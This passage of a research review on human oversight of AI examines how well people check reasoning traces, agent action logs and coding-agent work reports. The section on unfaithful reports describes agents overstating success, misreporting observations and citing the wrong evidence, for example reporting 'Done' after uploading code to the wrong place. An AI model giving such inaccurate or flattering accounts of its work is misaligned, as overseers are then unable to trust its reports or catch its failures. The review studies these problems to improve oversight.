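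A reader who chose the restatement was wrong about the deletion but correctly noticed that the two sentences contain the same fact. Deleting one sentence at a time cannot detect reliance on information that appears twice. The test also treats a change in what the model writes next as a change in its reasoning, even if the model would have reached the same fact two sentences later and given the same answer. Because the model always takes the most likely word, a filler phrase that raises a word's probability from 49% to 51% counts as an influence.

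The study did not include text written by people. Someone can understand a colleague's proof without knowing which "let's see" affected the wording of the next line. Levy and colleagues conclude that these models use language under very different rules from people, but to show this they would need to know how well readers do on the same test with human writing.

A more useful test for predicting a model's behaviour would change a fact in one step, say from 60 metres to 80, and ask readers whether the final answer will change. Readers who can predict this know which mistakes in the reasoning matter. The deletion test is still a reason to doubt the common shortcut of finding the sentence that seems to support a conclusion and confirming that it is correct. A supervisor who does this may not have checked anything the model relied on.

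### Reasoning that is pleasant to read

Developers train models to produce reasoning that leads to correct answers, but that reasoning isn't necessarily suited to human readers. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small language models on questions about events that overlap in time. The training examples contained DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, a summary of it, an explanation based on it, or a short correct derivation produced by a program. Three of the four models were most accurate when trained on R1's original reasoning.

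A separate group of 25 people rated each kind of text. R1's reasoning scored lowest on every measure of interpretability, averaging about 3.4 out of 5, and was by far the most tiring to read. The program's derivations scored between 4.6 and 4.9, though they were among the least useful for training. The interpretability ratings reflect how well people felt they could follow the text, and nobody tested whether they had followed it.

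In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six layouts of GPT-5's reasoning and found that ratings and performance can diverge. They chose problems that the model solved correctly in every layout, then planted a single error in some of the texts. Fifty participants looked for the errors and later said which layout they preferred.

| Layout | Preferred it overall | Located the planted error | Saw an error in a correct text |
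|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with almost no reasoning | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Most common of several attempts, with the level of agreement | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Plan first, then the steps | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Question divided into smaller questions | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template, then its application | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

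The plan was the most popular layout but one of the worst for finding errors. Dividing the question into parts worked nearly as well as plain steps for locating a real error, but it also produced the most false alarms. The false-alarm figures come from few judgements, because each person assessed only one text per layout. If about half of those texts were correct, the gap between 7.7% and 20.8% amounts to about three answers. The gap between plain steps and plans in locating errors is much larger.

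A layout designed for checking fared no better. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) tested reasoning text in which each step contained everything needed to verify it and linked to the steps it drew on. This text was about three times as long as ordinary reasoning text. Eighty people judged answers to mathematics problems using one layout or the other. Half the answers were wrong. People with the new layout rated it easier to use and more useful than the others rated theirs, but they judged 62% of the answers correctly, compared with 68% for the others. The difference was not significant.

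More worryingly, a smaller share of people noticed any mistake with the new layout (13 of 37) than with ordinary text (24 of 43). The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that a more convenient layout makes people more critical.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve their decisions overall. Later evidence is mixed. Lim and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues (2025) in which explanations increased reliance on wrong answers. Schröppel cites an experiment by Schelhorn and colleagues (2025) in which showing reasoning text improved how people worked with a language model.

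Two other papers that Lim and colleagues cite may explain the mixture. Fok and Weld (2024) argue that explanations help when they allow people to verify the answer, and Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that people check when the effort is low enough. A reader can verify a line of arithmetic by redoing it in seconds, but a plausible plan contains nothing to check against the facts.

### Checking a log of actions

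An agent that browses the web can leave a log of every page it opened and every button it pressed, along with screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use such logs to check Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

The first study used the existing log, which participants found long and repetitive. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong result. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, but the order contained only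 two.

The second study compared three shorter presentations: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a written summary with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the checklist. Each presentation came with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying that the process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy, because an action can be badly executed even when the sequence is sensible. The checklist took longer to use, and some participants felt lost without the sequence of events.

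For the third study, the researchers linked a checklist to the full log. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking on it brought up the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary log. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged 72.9% of answers correctly with the ordinary log (35 of 48) and 77.1% with the checklist (37 of 48).

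Those two extra judgements were unrelated to catching errors. The counts in this table follow from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

| | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Correct answers that people rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
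| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence after accepting a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

With the ordinary log, people were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones. With the new interface, that difference disappeared. Rechecking answers whenever a reviewer felt unsure would therefore have caught some of the errors with the ordinary log, but probably few with the new interface.

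With only 12 participants, these estimates are rough. The 95% interval for the rise in confidence after a wrongly accepted answer runs from almost zero to nearly two standard deviations, and the interval for the time saved includes zero. Participants could also browse the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two conditions.

The ticks are a plausible cause of the extra confidence. The researchers marked each requirement according to the agent's own log, because a real system would have only the log to rely on. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the reader still saw a green tick.

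### The shortcuts developers take

Few people check a log line by line outside a study. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use coding agents at work. The developers rarely watched an agent while it ran and did most of their checking afterwards. To keep the checking manageable, they relied on four assumptions: that the agent had followed its plan, that code that passed its tests was correct, that a quick look would reveal any problems, and that they could reasonably trust the agent in areas they did not know.

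Readers who make the first assumption treat a plan as a summary of the work, even though the agent wrote it before starting. One developer compared the plan with what he wanted and did not care what the agent did in between. This can work if the plan is detailed and the tasks are small, as they were for most of these developers. It fails when the agent departs from the plan, for example by replacing a step that turns out to be impossible.

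Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having more code than anyone has time to read. Their interviews show which shortcuts developers take but cannot show how often each one fails. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at the same company, and the interviews took place in mid-2025, when agents handled smaller jobs than they do now.

The programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which confident participants left most of the hidden defects in place, shows how often participants took the shortcut about tests. The researchers examined where checking failed in each of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect. Participants relied on the supplied check alone in only six tasks. In 23, they did something extra that was too general to help, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its code. In 40, they examined a specific risk,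 and 35 of those checks produced evidence of the defect. Participants overlooked what the evidence meant in five of those 35 cases, and in another four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

One task was to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with one charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example would not, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. Participants could also find the defect by reading the code, but a test would reveal it only if they thought to include a refund.

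Beginners resolved 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, much as experience with AI had not helped people trace dependencies in reasoning text. People who often use an agent may learn how to get work out of it but not where it goes wrong, because they can't learn from defects they don't notice.

Participants resolved 28% of the defects in the first round and 51% in the second. Between rounds, they saw the results of their first three tasks, but practice or differences between the tasks could also explain the improvement. They chose their checks better and interpreted the results better, but did not check more often. Their confidence hardly changed, so it remained a poor guide to whether they had found the problem. Their sense of how thorough they had been was a better guide. Participants who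 caught one defect and missed another rated their thoroughness, on average, almost a point higher (out of five) on the task where they caught the defect.

### What unfaithful reports get wrong

Developers who skip the log and skim the code may read only the agent's work report closely. Yang and colleagues, who found unfaithful claims in 37.24% of 435 reports, also classified such claims. For the classification, they used real conversations in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. They sorted 339 claims into four categories, placing some in more than one.

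| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start normally. It hung. |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 pending tasks after adding four to a list of six. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed missing output on a trial mode, but the user had a record of that mode producing the output. |
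| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported that a fix was live and healthy, but the health check came from the previous version. |

Most of the overstatements rested on real work. In one case, an agent combined two versions of some code, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded the code to the wrong place, so the user's original request had not been met. A reader who spot-checked the tests would have found that they had passed. The mistake was to conclude from this that the job was finished, which is also the inference a hurried reader is most likely to make without noticing.

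In this category, the most common problem was that the agent claimed the work was complete when a required part was missing (110 claims). In another 71, the work failed under a condition that the agent had promised in its report to cover. In another 56, the agent treated an edit or a limited check as proof that the whole thing worked.

These shares describe problems that users noticed. Users can easily refute a claim that a program works by running it, but they may never discover that an explanation of why it failed is wrong. Overstated success could therefore make up a smaller share of unfaithful claims in general. The 37.24% comes from a separate random sample that did not depend on users noticing a problem. However, that sample covers public projects by developers who had agreed to share their logs, and Yang and colleagues do not offer the figure as a general rate. Of the 162 affected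 reports in the sample, 100 contained more than one unfaithful claim.

Sorting out a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.6 minutes). Some of that went into finishing work the agent had said was complete.

Software can do part of the checking. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra instructions based on their categories, along with each report and the record of the work behind it. The model found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. It found only 60% when simply asked to look for unfaithful claims. The two procedures differed in more than the list of categories, so the comparison does not show how much the list helped. Human reviewers might benefit from such a list, but Yang and colleagues did not test this.

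### Agents' own estimates of success

Overstated reports would be less of a problem if agents could tell which of their results were doubtful. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 difficult programming tasks. After a coding agent wrote a solution, a second agent built on the same model read the code and estimated the probability that it was correct.

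| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | Ability to tell successes from failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The last column gives the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so at 0.5 the estimates are no better than guessing. These figures matter more than the overconfidence, because a reader could correct for overconfidence by subtracting 38 points from every estimate by GPT-5.2-Codex and still have little idea which solutions to inspect.

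The reviewing agent had not done the work, so its estimates are not the same as the claims in a work report, though it shared the coding agent's base model and had access to the finished code. All three models are about a year old, and the gap may be larger or smaller for current ones.

For all three models, estimates made before work began separated successes from failures slightly better than estimates made by a reviewer who had seen the solution, although the agent had less information beforehand. The differences are not significant, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution may distract the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one case, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it was unsure of a technical name the solution needed. After seeing a tidy solution, a reviewer estimated 82%, but the solution failed.

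Telling the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced the overconfidence. Across the models, the share of failed solutions with an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. One solution added a missing field to a list in a library catalogue. The ordinary reviewer gave it 85%, while the one looking for bugs gave it 25% after finding that a later part of the program would still drop the field. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions about equally, so they distinguished between the two only about as well as before.

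Asking several agents for an opinion may not help much either, because their agreement is strong evidence only if they make different mistakes. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, all three models made the same prediction about success or failure for 87% of tasks before the work began, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

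### How trust and overstatement compound

Suppose an agent fails at $F$ jobs and reports a share $o$ of those failures as successes. The reader checks a share $c$ of the reported successes, and checking misses a share $m$ of the defects. The number of failures that the reader accepts as successes is

$$F\,o\,\big[(1-c) + c\,m\big] .$$

The first term in the brackets stands for reports that the reader never checks, and the second for checks that fail to find the defect. Because the terms multiply, an increase in overstatement does more damage when the reader checks less. The table shows the results for an agent that succeeds at 35 of 100 jobs and a reader who misses 60% of defects when checking. The 60% figure is close to the rate in the programming experiment, but the other numbers are invented.

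| Failures reported as successes | Reported successes checked | Failures accepted | Success rate as the reader sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | All | 16 | 51% |
| 40% | Half | 21 | 56% |
| 80% | All | 31 | 66% |
| 80% | Half | 42 | 77% |

A reader who extrapolates from the agent's record, shown in the last column, will believe that it succeeds about three times in four, when it actually succeeds about one time in three. That belief gives the reader a reason to check less, which hides more failures and makes the record look even better. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues described how this begins. He examined an agent's work at first, decided that it was doing well, and then left it alone.

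An agent that overstates its work by reporting failures as successes also hides the events that would make a reader more careful. In the programming experiment, participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct result came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. The second figure comes from six people, so the contrast is only suggestive. If it holds up, an agent that reports its failures honestly gives readers regular reasons to look closely.

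$m$ is fixed in the formula, but it probably rises when the reader checks only what the report mentions. If an agent forgot about refunds, its report will not list a refund test, and a reader who checks only the listed tests will not notice that one is missing. None of these studies measured trust and overstatement together, so the size of their combined effect is unknown.

Better reports could lower both $o$ and $m$. Yang and colleagues propose that a report should state the version it describes, the conditions under which the agent tested it and what remains unchecked. The agent whose plugin hung could have written that its test with a stand-in program had succeeded and that it had not yet tried the real one. A reader would then know what to try next. The researchers have not yet tested whether such reports change people's decisions.

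A reader can also estimate how many reported successes are false by choosing some at random and checking them thoroughly, however good they look. For the agent in the last row of the table, 52 of the 87 reported successes are false, so 20 such checks would find about 12 false ones.

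## What the designer assumes the reader knows

Designers of summaries rely on readers already knowing something about the task and the agent, and they usually have to guess how much. If they guess wrong, even an accurate summary can be useless to the reader.

### Assumptions behind the methods

The designer's most basic assumption is that the reader knows the task well enough to recognise a wrong action. Summaries made of critical states depend on this assumption. In the Pong study, one wrong action greatly reduced trust, presumably because anyone can see which way a paddle has to move. Someone who doesn't know what two HIV drugs do wouldn't recognise a bad prescription. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses decision theory to make the same point, that a person with no prior information about how the evidence relates to the right answer has no grounds for judging the AI's answer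 or its explanation.

Methods based on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) require the reader to know more. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) assume that the reader knows everything about the environment and the agent's task except how much the agent values each feature.

The reader must therefore also describe situations by the same features as the designer. Any method that writes the reward as a weighted sum of features relies on this assumption, which was false for the people who explained a colour-seeking agent by its position on the screen. Demonstrations chosen to show the value of each colour don't help someone much if they aren't thinking about colour. Lee and colleagues avoided the problem by telling participants the features before the first demonstration, which is easy for a puzzle with three features but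 much harder for a car.

Many methods assume that the reader understands each example as intended. SCOT, the algorithm that covers every inequality with as few demonstrations as possible, does not add demonstrations to repeat a point, so a reader who misses it the first time stays wrong.

Other methods assume the reader starts with no strong expectation. *Showing versus Doing* (2026), which models teaching by demonstration, gives every reward function the same prior probability. Suppose an example is nine times as likely under the agent's real goal as under the alternative. A reader who initially thought the two goals equally likely would then give the real goal a probability of 0.90. A reader who initially gave it 0.05 would reach only 0.32 and need more examples, which a summary designed for the first reader won't contain.

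Finally, nearly all these models assume that readers update consistently. People often don't, as when they adjusted their estimates of an AI assistant's accuracy too little. Exact IRL is the worst affected. If a demonstration shows that the robot's penalty for mud is at least twice its penalty for a move, the reader may still answer a question as if mud had no penalty. No set of weights fits both the demonstration and that answer, so exact IRL can no longer model the reader.

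### Estimating a reader's beliefs by quiz

A designer can rely less on these assumptions by asking readers what they know. Qian, Huang and Unhelkar (2024), in *PPS*, present Personalized Policy Summarization, a method that alternates between quizzing a reader and choosing examples to correct the misunderstandings the quiz reveals. Their motivating case is a first responder deciding which jobs to give a rescue drone.

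The designer begins by listing candidate policies, the rules a reader might think the robot follows, one of which must be the real policy, $\pi_R$. For a robot that docks at the nearest odd-numbered door of five, the researchers used 32 candidates, one for each combination of doors. For a robot that does four rescue jobs in a fixed order, they used the 24 possible orders. The method keeps an estimate $b(\pi_i)$ of how strongly the reader believes in each candidate, starting with equal weight on every candidate.

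It then sets a quiz. Each question shows a state and asks what the robot will do there. The method assumes that the reader picks one candidate, $h$, according to their beliefs and uses it for the whole quiz. It therefore chooses the state $s$ in which the reader's answer $a_U$ would leave the least uncertainty about $h$:

$$s_q = \arg\min_{s}\; H(h \mid a_U;\, s) .$$

$H$ is the conditional entropy, which measures the average uncertainty left after the answer. Questions on which all the candidates agree are useless, since any reader would answer them the same way.

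After the quiz, the method finds the candidate $z$ that best explains all the answers and raises its share of the estimate. With the setting that the researchers chose, their formula simplifies to

$$b(\pi_i) \leftarrow \frac{2\,b(\pi_i) + \mathbf{1}[i = z]}{3} ,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[i=z]$ is 1 for the candidate $z$ and 0 for the others. The latest quiz always counts for a third.

Next comes an example $e$, consisting of a state $s$ and the robot's action $a$. The reader understands it with probability $p_c$ and otherwise learns nothing from it:

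$$b(\pi_i \mid e) = p_c\,\frac{\pi_i(a \mid s)\,b(\pi_i)}{\sum_j \pi_j(a \mid s)\,b(\pi_j)} + (1-p_c)\,b(\pi_i) .$$

The method starts with $p_c = 0.5$ and later sets it to the share of quiz questions the reader has answered correctly so far. It shows whichever example would most increase its estimate of the reader's belief in the real policy, updates the estimate and chooses again. Planning a whole sequence might give better results, but choosing one example at a time is fast enough to do while the reader waits.

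### One update with two candidates

Suppose a rescue robot puts out the fire and then clears the debris, and the only other candidate policy clears the debris first. In states where the two policies differ, each takes its own move with probability 0.9 and the other's with probability 0.1. The estimate starts at 0.5 for each policy, which is one bit of uncertainty. A question about a state where the policies differ would reduce the uncertainty to 0.47 bits on average, and a question about a state where they agree would leave it at one bit, so the method selects the first kind.

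The reader answers four such questions and expects the robot to head for the debris in three of them. "Debris first" explains these answers 81 times as well as "fire first", so it is $z$. The reader was right once in four, so $p_c$ becomes 0.25. The robot then demonstrates going to the fire. For a reader who understands this, the belief in "fire first" would rise to

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.33}{0.9 \times 0.33 + 0.1 \times 0.67} \approx 0.82 ,$$

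and the new estimate is $0.25 \times 0.82 + 0.75 \times 0.33 \approx 0.45$.

| Step | Estimated belief in "fire first" | Estimated belief in "debris first" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After the quiz | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| After one example | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| After a second example of the same kind | 0.56 | 0.44 |

The value of $p_c$ scales the effect of every example equally, so it doesn't change which example is best at a given step. But a low value leaves much of the estimated belief in the wrong policy, so at later steps the method keeps choosing examples that contradict that policy.

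However, the way the method sets $p_c$ is questionable. This reader got three questions wrong because of a mistaken expectation, which is weak evidence of how well they follow a demonstration. Had they got all four wrong, $p_c$ would have been zero, and by the formula no example could have taught them anything. The method is therefore most likely to treat readers with the firmest wrong beliefs as unable to learn, although they need it most.

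### The studies with people

With simulated readers, the method's estimate of their beliefs was close to correct after about three quizzes of four questions each. Those readers learned from examples by exactly the rule the method assumes, so the simulations could not test that rule.

In the first study with people, Qian and colleagues gave 33 online participants a description of the robot's aim, such as "The robot will go to the closest door but avoid door 4." They then set three quizzes, without showing any examples, to test whether the method could identify the policy they had described.

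| | Navigation | Rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of correct answers out of 12 | 5.97 | 9.09 |
| People for whom the method found the described policy | 2 of 33 | 12 of 33 |
| People for whom it found a very similar policy instead | 12 of 33 | 7 of 33 |

Guessing among five possible actions would give 2.4 correct answers, so the descriptions helped, but people were still far from able to predict the robot. Qian and colleagues suggest that people may not have paid attention or that the descriptions may have lacked detail. A lack of detail seems likely for navigation, where the robot has to enter each door facing forwards and from a particular side, and prefers moving forward to turning. A person can know which door the robot is heading for and still not know whether it will turn now or later.

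The same result makes the method's score hard to interpret. The researchers counted the method as right when it recovered the described policy, but many participants evidently did not hold the belief the description was meant to give them. If someone misread the description and the method correctly detected this, the researchers still counted it as a failure.

The second study compared personalised summaries with common ones. The researchers randomly split 30 Rice University students into two groups of 15. For each task, everyone saw the same six examples of an old policy and took three quizzes. The researchers then told them that a software update might have changed the robot's behaviour. Each person saw three examples of the new policy, took two short quizzes and saw three more examples. The quiz answers influenced the choice of examples only in the personalised group. Nobody learned which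 answers were right.

Afterwards, participants ranked the robot's goals in order of priority, leaving out false ones.

| Task | Average score, common summary | Average score, personalised summary |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 70.77% | 86.15% |
| Rescue | 76.92% | 88.46% |

Qian and colleagues call these improvements significant but report neither the test nor a p-value. People in the personalised group also scored higher on questions about the robot's next action and about what a human teammate should do, but the researchers do not call that difference significant. The study is therefore better evidence that personalised examples helped people understand what the robot was trying to do than that they helped people predict its moves. A stricter comparison would give some participants examples chosen for somebody else, to show whether the benefit came from matching the examples to the person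 or just from using a different selection.

### Teaching without a list of candidates

Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein, in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025* (edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), object to lists of candidate policies or rewards because the true one has to be on the list and the computation grows with the list's length. If a designer lists every possible order of a set of jobs, the list grows from 24 orders for four jobs to 40,320 for eight.

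Their method represents the reader's current belief by $N$ reward functions $\tilde R_i$, sampled from all those that the reader might hold. It scores an action in a demonstration by

$$\frac{P(a \mid s, R^*)}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i P(a \mid s, \tilde R_i)} ,$$

where $R^*$ is the agent's real reward. If the agent would take an action with probability 0.9 and the reader's beliefs give it 0.3 on average, it scores 3. If the reader already expects it with probability 0.9, it scores 1. The method then plans a whole demonstration that collects high scores, so it shows the agent doing characteristic things that the reader would not have predicted.

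In simulations, this brought the modelled belief closer to the real reward than ordinary demonstrations did. Choudhury and colleagues have not yet tested it with people. They calculate what a Bayesian reader would conclude from the demonstrations and don't ask the actual reader, so their estimate of the reader's belief may be wrong for anyone who missed a point or started with different ideas.

Lee and colleagues combine tests with the learner's beliefs about rewards to address a problem in their earlier work. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choosing demonstrations by what the learner was likely to expect raised scores on difficult tests but lowered them on easy ones. The researchers suspect that the lessons moved on before people had mastered the early points.

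Closed-loop teaching is a new approach in which each answer affects what the learner sees next. In one demonstration, a delivery robot makes a detour of two extra moves to avoid mud, which shows that its penalty for mud is at least twice its penalty for a move. In another, it goes through mud to avoid a detour of four extra moves, which sets an upper limit on the mud penalty. The learner then predicts the robot's path on a new map. After a wrong answer, the learner sees the correct path, a simpler demonstration of the missed point and another test. If the learner fails that test too, tests with feedback continue until the learner gets one right.

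Lee and colleagues track what the learner believes with a particle filter, a large collection of points that each stand for one possible set of reward weights. A demonstration or a wrong answer divides the space of reward weights in two. Points on the side that fits still count fully, and points on the other side count less the further they are from the boundary. Because no point drops to zero immediately, the model can handle a learner who contradicts an earlier lesson. If the contradictions become too great, the filter starts again.

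The researchers analysed data from 204 people, split equally among three teaching methods. One group saw only demonstrations, one also took tests with feedback, and one received the full closed loop. The median total of demonstrations and tests was the same for all three groups. Everyone then predicted the agent's path on six new maps in each of two games. The researchers scored the predictions by regret, the reward lost compared with the best path.

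Average regret was 0.42 with demonstrations only, 0.29 with tests and feedback, and 0.24 with the full loop. The full loop's 43% reduction compared with demonstrations only was significant (p = 0.027), but the group with tests and feedback did not differ significantly from either of the others. Most of the benefit came from the harder game, in which the agent could pick up a skateboard. Regret in that game fell from 0.62 to 0.33. This study is stronger evidence for adapting to the reader than the study with 30 students, and it measured prediction directly. Its results also suggest that adapting helps little when a fixed set of demonstrations already makes the behaviour clear.

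### What an AI background changes

Designers who can't quiz every reader might group people by background instead. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) studied how 96 students taking an AI course and 83 people with no knowledge of AI or programming read the same explanations. Everyone watched three robots cross a field of boulders and lava to fetch supplies. The robots took identical actions. One gave reasons for its moves in plain language, one only announced them ("I will move right"), and one displayed its action values as unlabelled numbers.

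Participants ranked the robots on how understandable, intelligent and friendly they seemed, how much confidence they inspired, and how willing participants were to give them a second chance. The robot that gave reasons did best overall. The groups differed mainly over the other two robots. People without an AI background preferred the robot that made announcements to the one that gave numbers on everything except intelligence, where they had no clear preference. The students also found the announcements easier to understand, but they rated the robot that gave numbers as more intelligent (p = 0.011).

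Both groups trusted the numbers more than they should have, for different reasons. Many students took them as a sign of an algorithm they could inspect and debug, even if they couldn't say what the numbers meant. Action values show which move the agent prefers but not why. Some people without a background were impressed because the display was obscure, and one wrote, "Because I could not understand [NR's] output, I deemed it to be intelligent." They also used the announcements to confirm that the robot was doing what it said, which the designers had not intended.

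The robots behaved identically, so none of these differences reflected what the robots could do. Ehsan and colleagues measured impressions and did not ask anyone to predict a robot's next move, so the study cannot show which group would have predicted better.

Other studies give little reason to think that knowing about AI helps much with prediction. In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024), 149 people checked a system that flags toxic comments and highlights the words behind each decision. Experience with AI predicted neither their trust nor their score on questions about how the system worked (p = 0.57 for the score). Older people and those more open to new ideas scored somewhat lower. But participants rated their AI experience at 3.15 out of 10 on average, and none rated it above 6, so the study provides little evidence about experts.

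*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases in which an AI's suggestion differed from a person's first choice.

| | People with AI experience | People without |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong | 32.3% | 40.2% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right | 47.1% | 51.0% |

Experienced people were misled less often, but they also rejected more good advice. The gap between justified and unjustified switching was 15 percentage points for them and 11 for the others, so most of the difference between the groups seems to be a general reluctance to switch, with perhaps a little more discernment. The most misleading format was bar charts for experienced people (59.0%) and text for the others (73.3%).

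Knowledge of the task seems more useful. In the programming experiment, programming skill helped people resolve the hidden defects, but experience with AI agents did not. Even so, people don't always act on what they know. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants who already knew something about a factual claim said they relied more on their own knowledge, but they agreed with the AI's verdict about as often as those who knew nothing.

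Explanations can also make experts perform worse. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) cites work by Paleja and colleagues that found this effect, possibly because the explanations disrupted an understanding that already worked. The paper's own data show a difference in the same direction, but it was not significant (p = 0.136).

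The evidence is clearer that an AI background changes what people trust than that it changes what they can predict. Nimmo and colleagues question the value of tailoring explanations to personal traits. Their criticism does not apply to quizzes, which adapt to a reader's mistakes rather than to their traits.

### The costs of adapting

Quizzes take time. In the study with 30 students, each task involved 18 questions alongside 12 examples, and the designer would need a new quiz whenever an update changed the robot. Quizzes add less time if questions replace some of the examples, as they did in closed-loop teaching, where people learned more from the same number of interactions. Most of the students also wanted some questions, and 16 of the 30 would have chosen to spend a quarter of their time on them.

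The method's dependence on its list of candidates is harder to fix. If a reader thinks the robot avoids windows, none of the 32 door policies expresses that belief, and the method will assign the reader the nearest one. It may then choose examples that correct a mistake the reader never made. A designer could ask readers whose answers no candidate explains well to describe their idea in words. Qian and colleagues considered asking everyone for a description, but found that readers often can't put their beliefs into words and that the descriptions are hard to turn into a policy.

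The method also has difficulty separating candidate policies that are nearly the same. In navigation, it found a similar policy for 12 people, which matched the described one in 96.47% of states. The difference is harmless if the remaining states, about 14 of the 400, are unimportant. But if they include the moment when the robot chooses between two doors, the reader will be wrong about what they need to know.

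A more serious risk is that a system can use its estimate of a reader's beliefs to win approval. Personalized Policy Summarization chooses examples that increase belief in the real policy, but a seller could use the same estimate to choose the examples that best confirm what a buyer hopes. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) warns that someone could exploit people's faith in numbers by showing them manipulated values. Even an honest designer could do harm by giving each group the format it finds most convincing, since people without AI experience found text most convincing whether the AI was right or wrong.

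Readers' ratings do little to reveal a designer's wrong assumptions about what they know. In the study of closed-loop teaching, people who received the full loop predicted the agent better than the others did, but did not rate their understanding of it significantly higher (p = 0.41). In the harder game, people who took tests without further demonstrations rated the teaching as less usable than those who took no tests (2.64 against 3.21 out of 5), and several asked for more demonstrations to clear up their confusion. A designer guided by these ratings would have had reason to drop the tests and might not have chosen the full loop, even though it worked best.

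## Testing what readers infer

The easiest way to evaluate a summary is to ask readers whether they understand and trust the agent, and researchers still rely on this. *CausalXRL* (2026) reports average ratings of 4.38 to 4.63 for how understandable, satisfying and sufficient its explanations were, and concludes that participants found them highly effective. *ReShap* (2026) had people work out an agent's next action, but in its "trust calibration task" they only rated how much they trusted each agent. A trust rating measures calibration only if researchers compare it with what the agent can do.

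People also overrate their own understanding, a tendency psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood things such as zips and can openers, then to explain in writing how a few of them work. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain them, as *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes.

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) found the same illusion among 107 people who studied a system that predicts whether borrowers will miss a payment. After seeing only the predictions, participants rated their understanding at 4.33 out of 7. Explanations of how each fact about a borrower affected the prediction raised this to 4.75, which would have looked like a success if the study had ended there. Participants then answered eight questions about what the system would predict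 and got 2.66 right on average, compared with 1.86 for guessing. Taking the test hardly changed their ratings, but seeing their results lowered the ratings to 3.64, below where they had started.

Explanations can raise people's confidence without changing their performance. *ACTER* (2024) compared two kinds of explanation for an agent's crashes. Both identified an earlier action that the agent could have changed, but only one showed a better alternative. Participants then had to work out, without any explanation, how to prevent new crashes. Both groups succeeded in about 42% of cases, but those who had seen the alternatives were more confident (p = 0.034).

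### Guessing a Ms. Pacman player's goal

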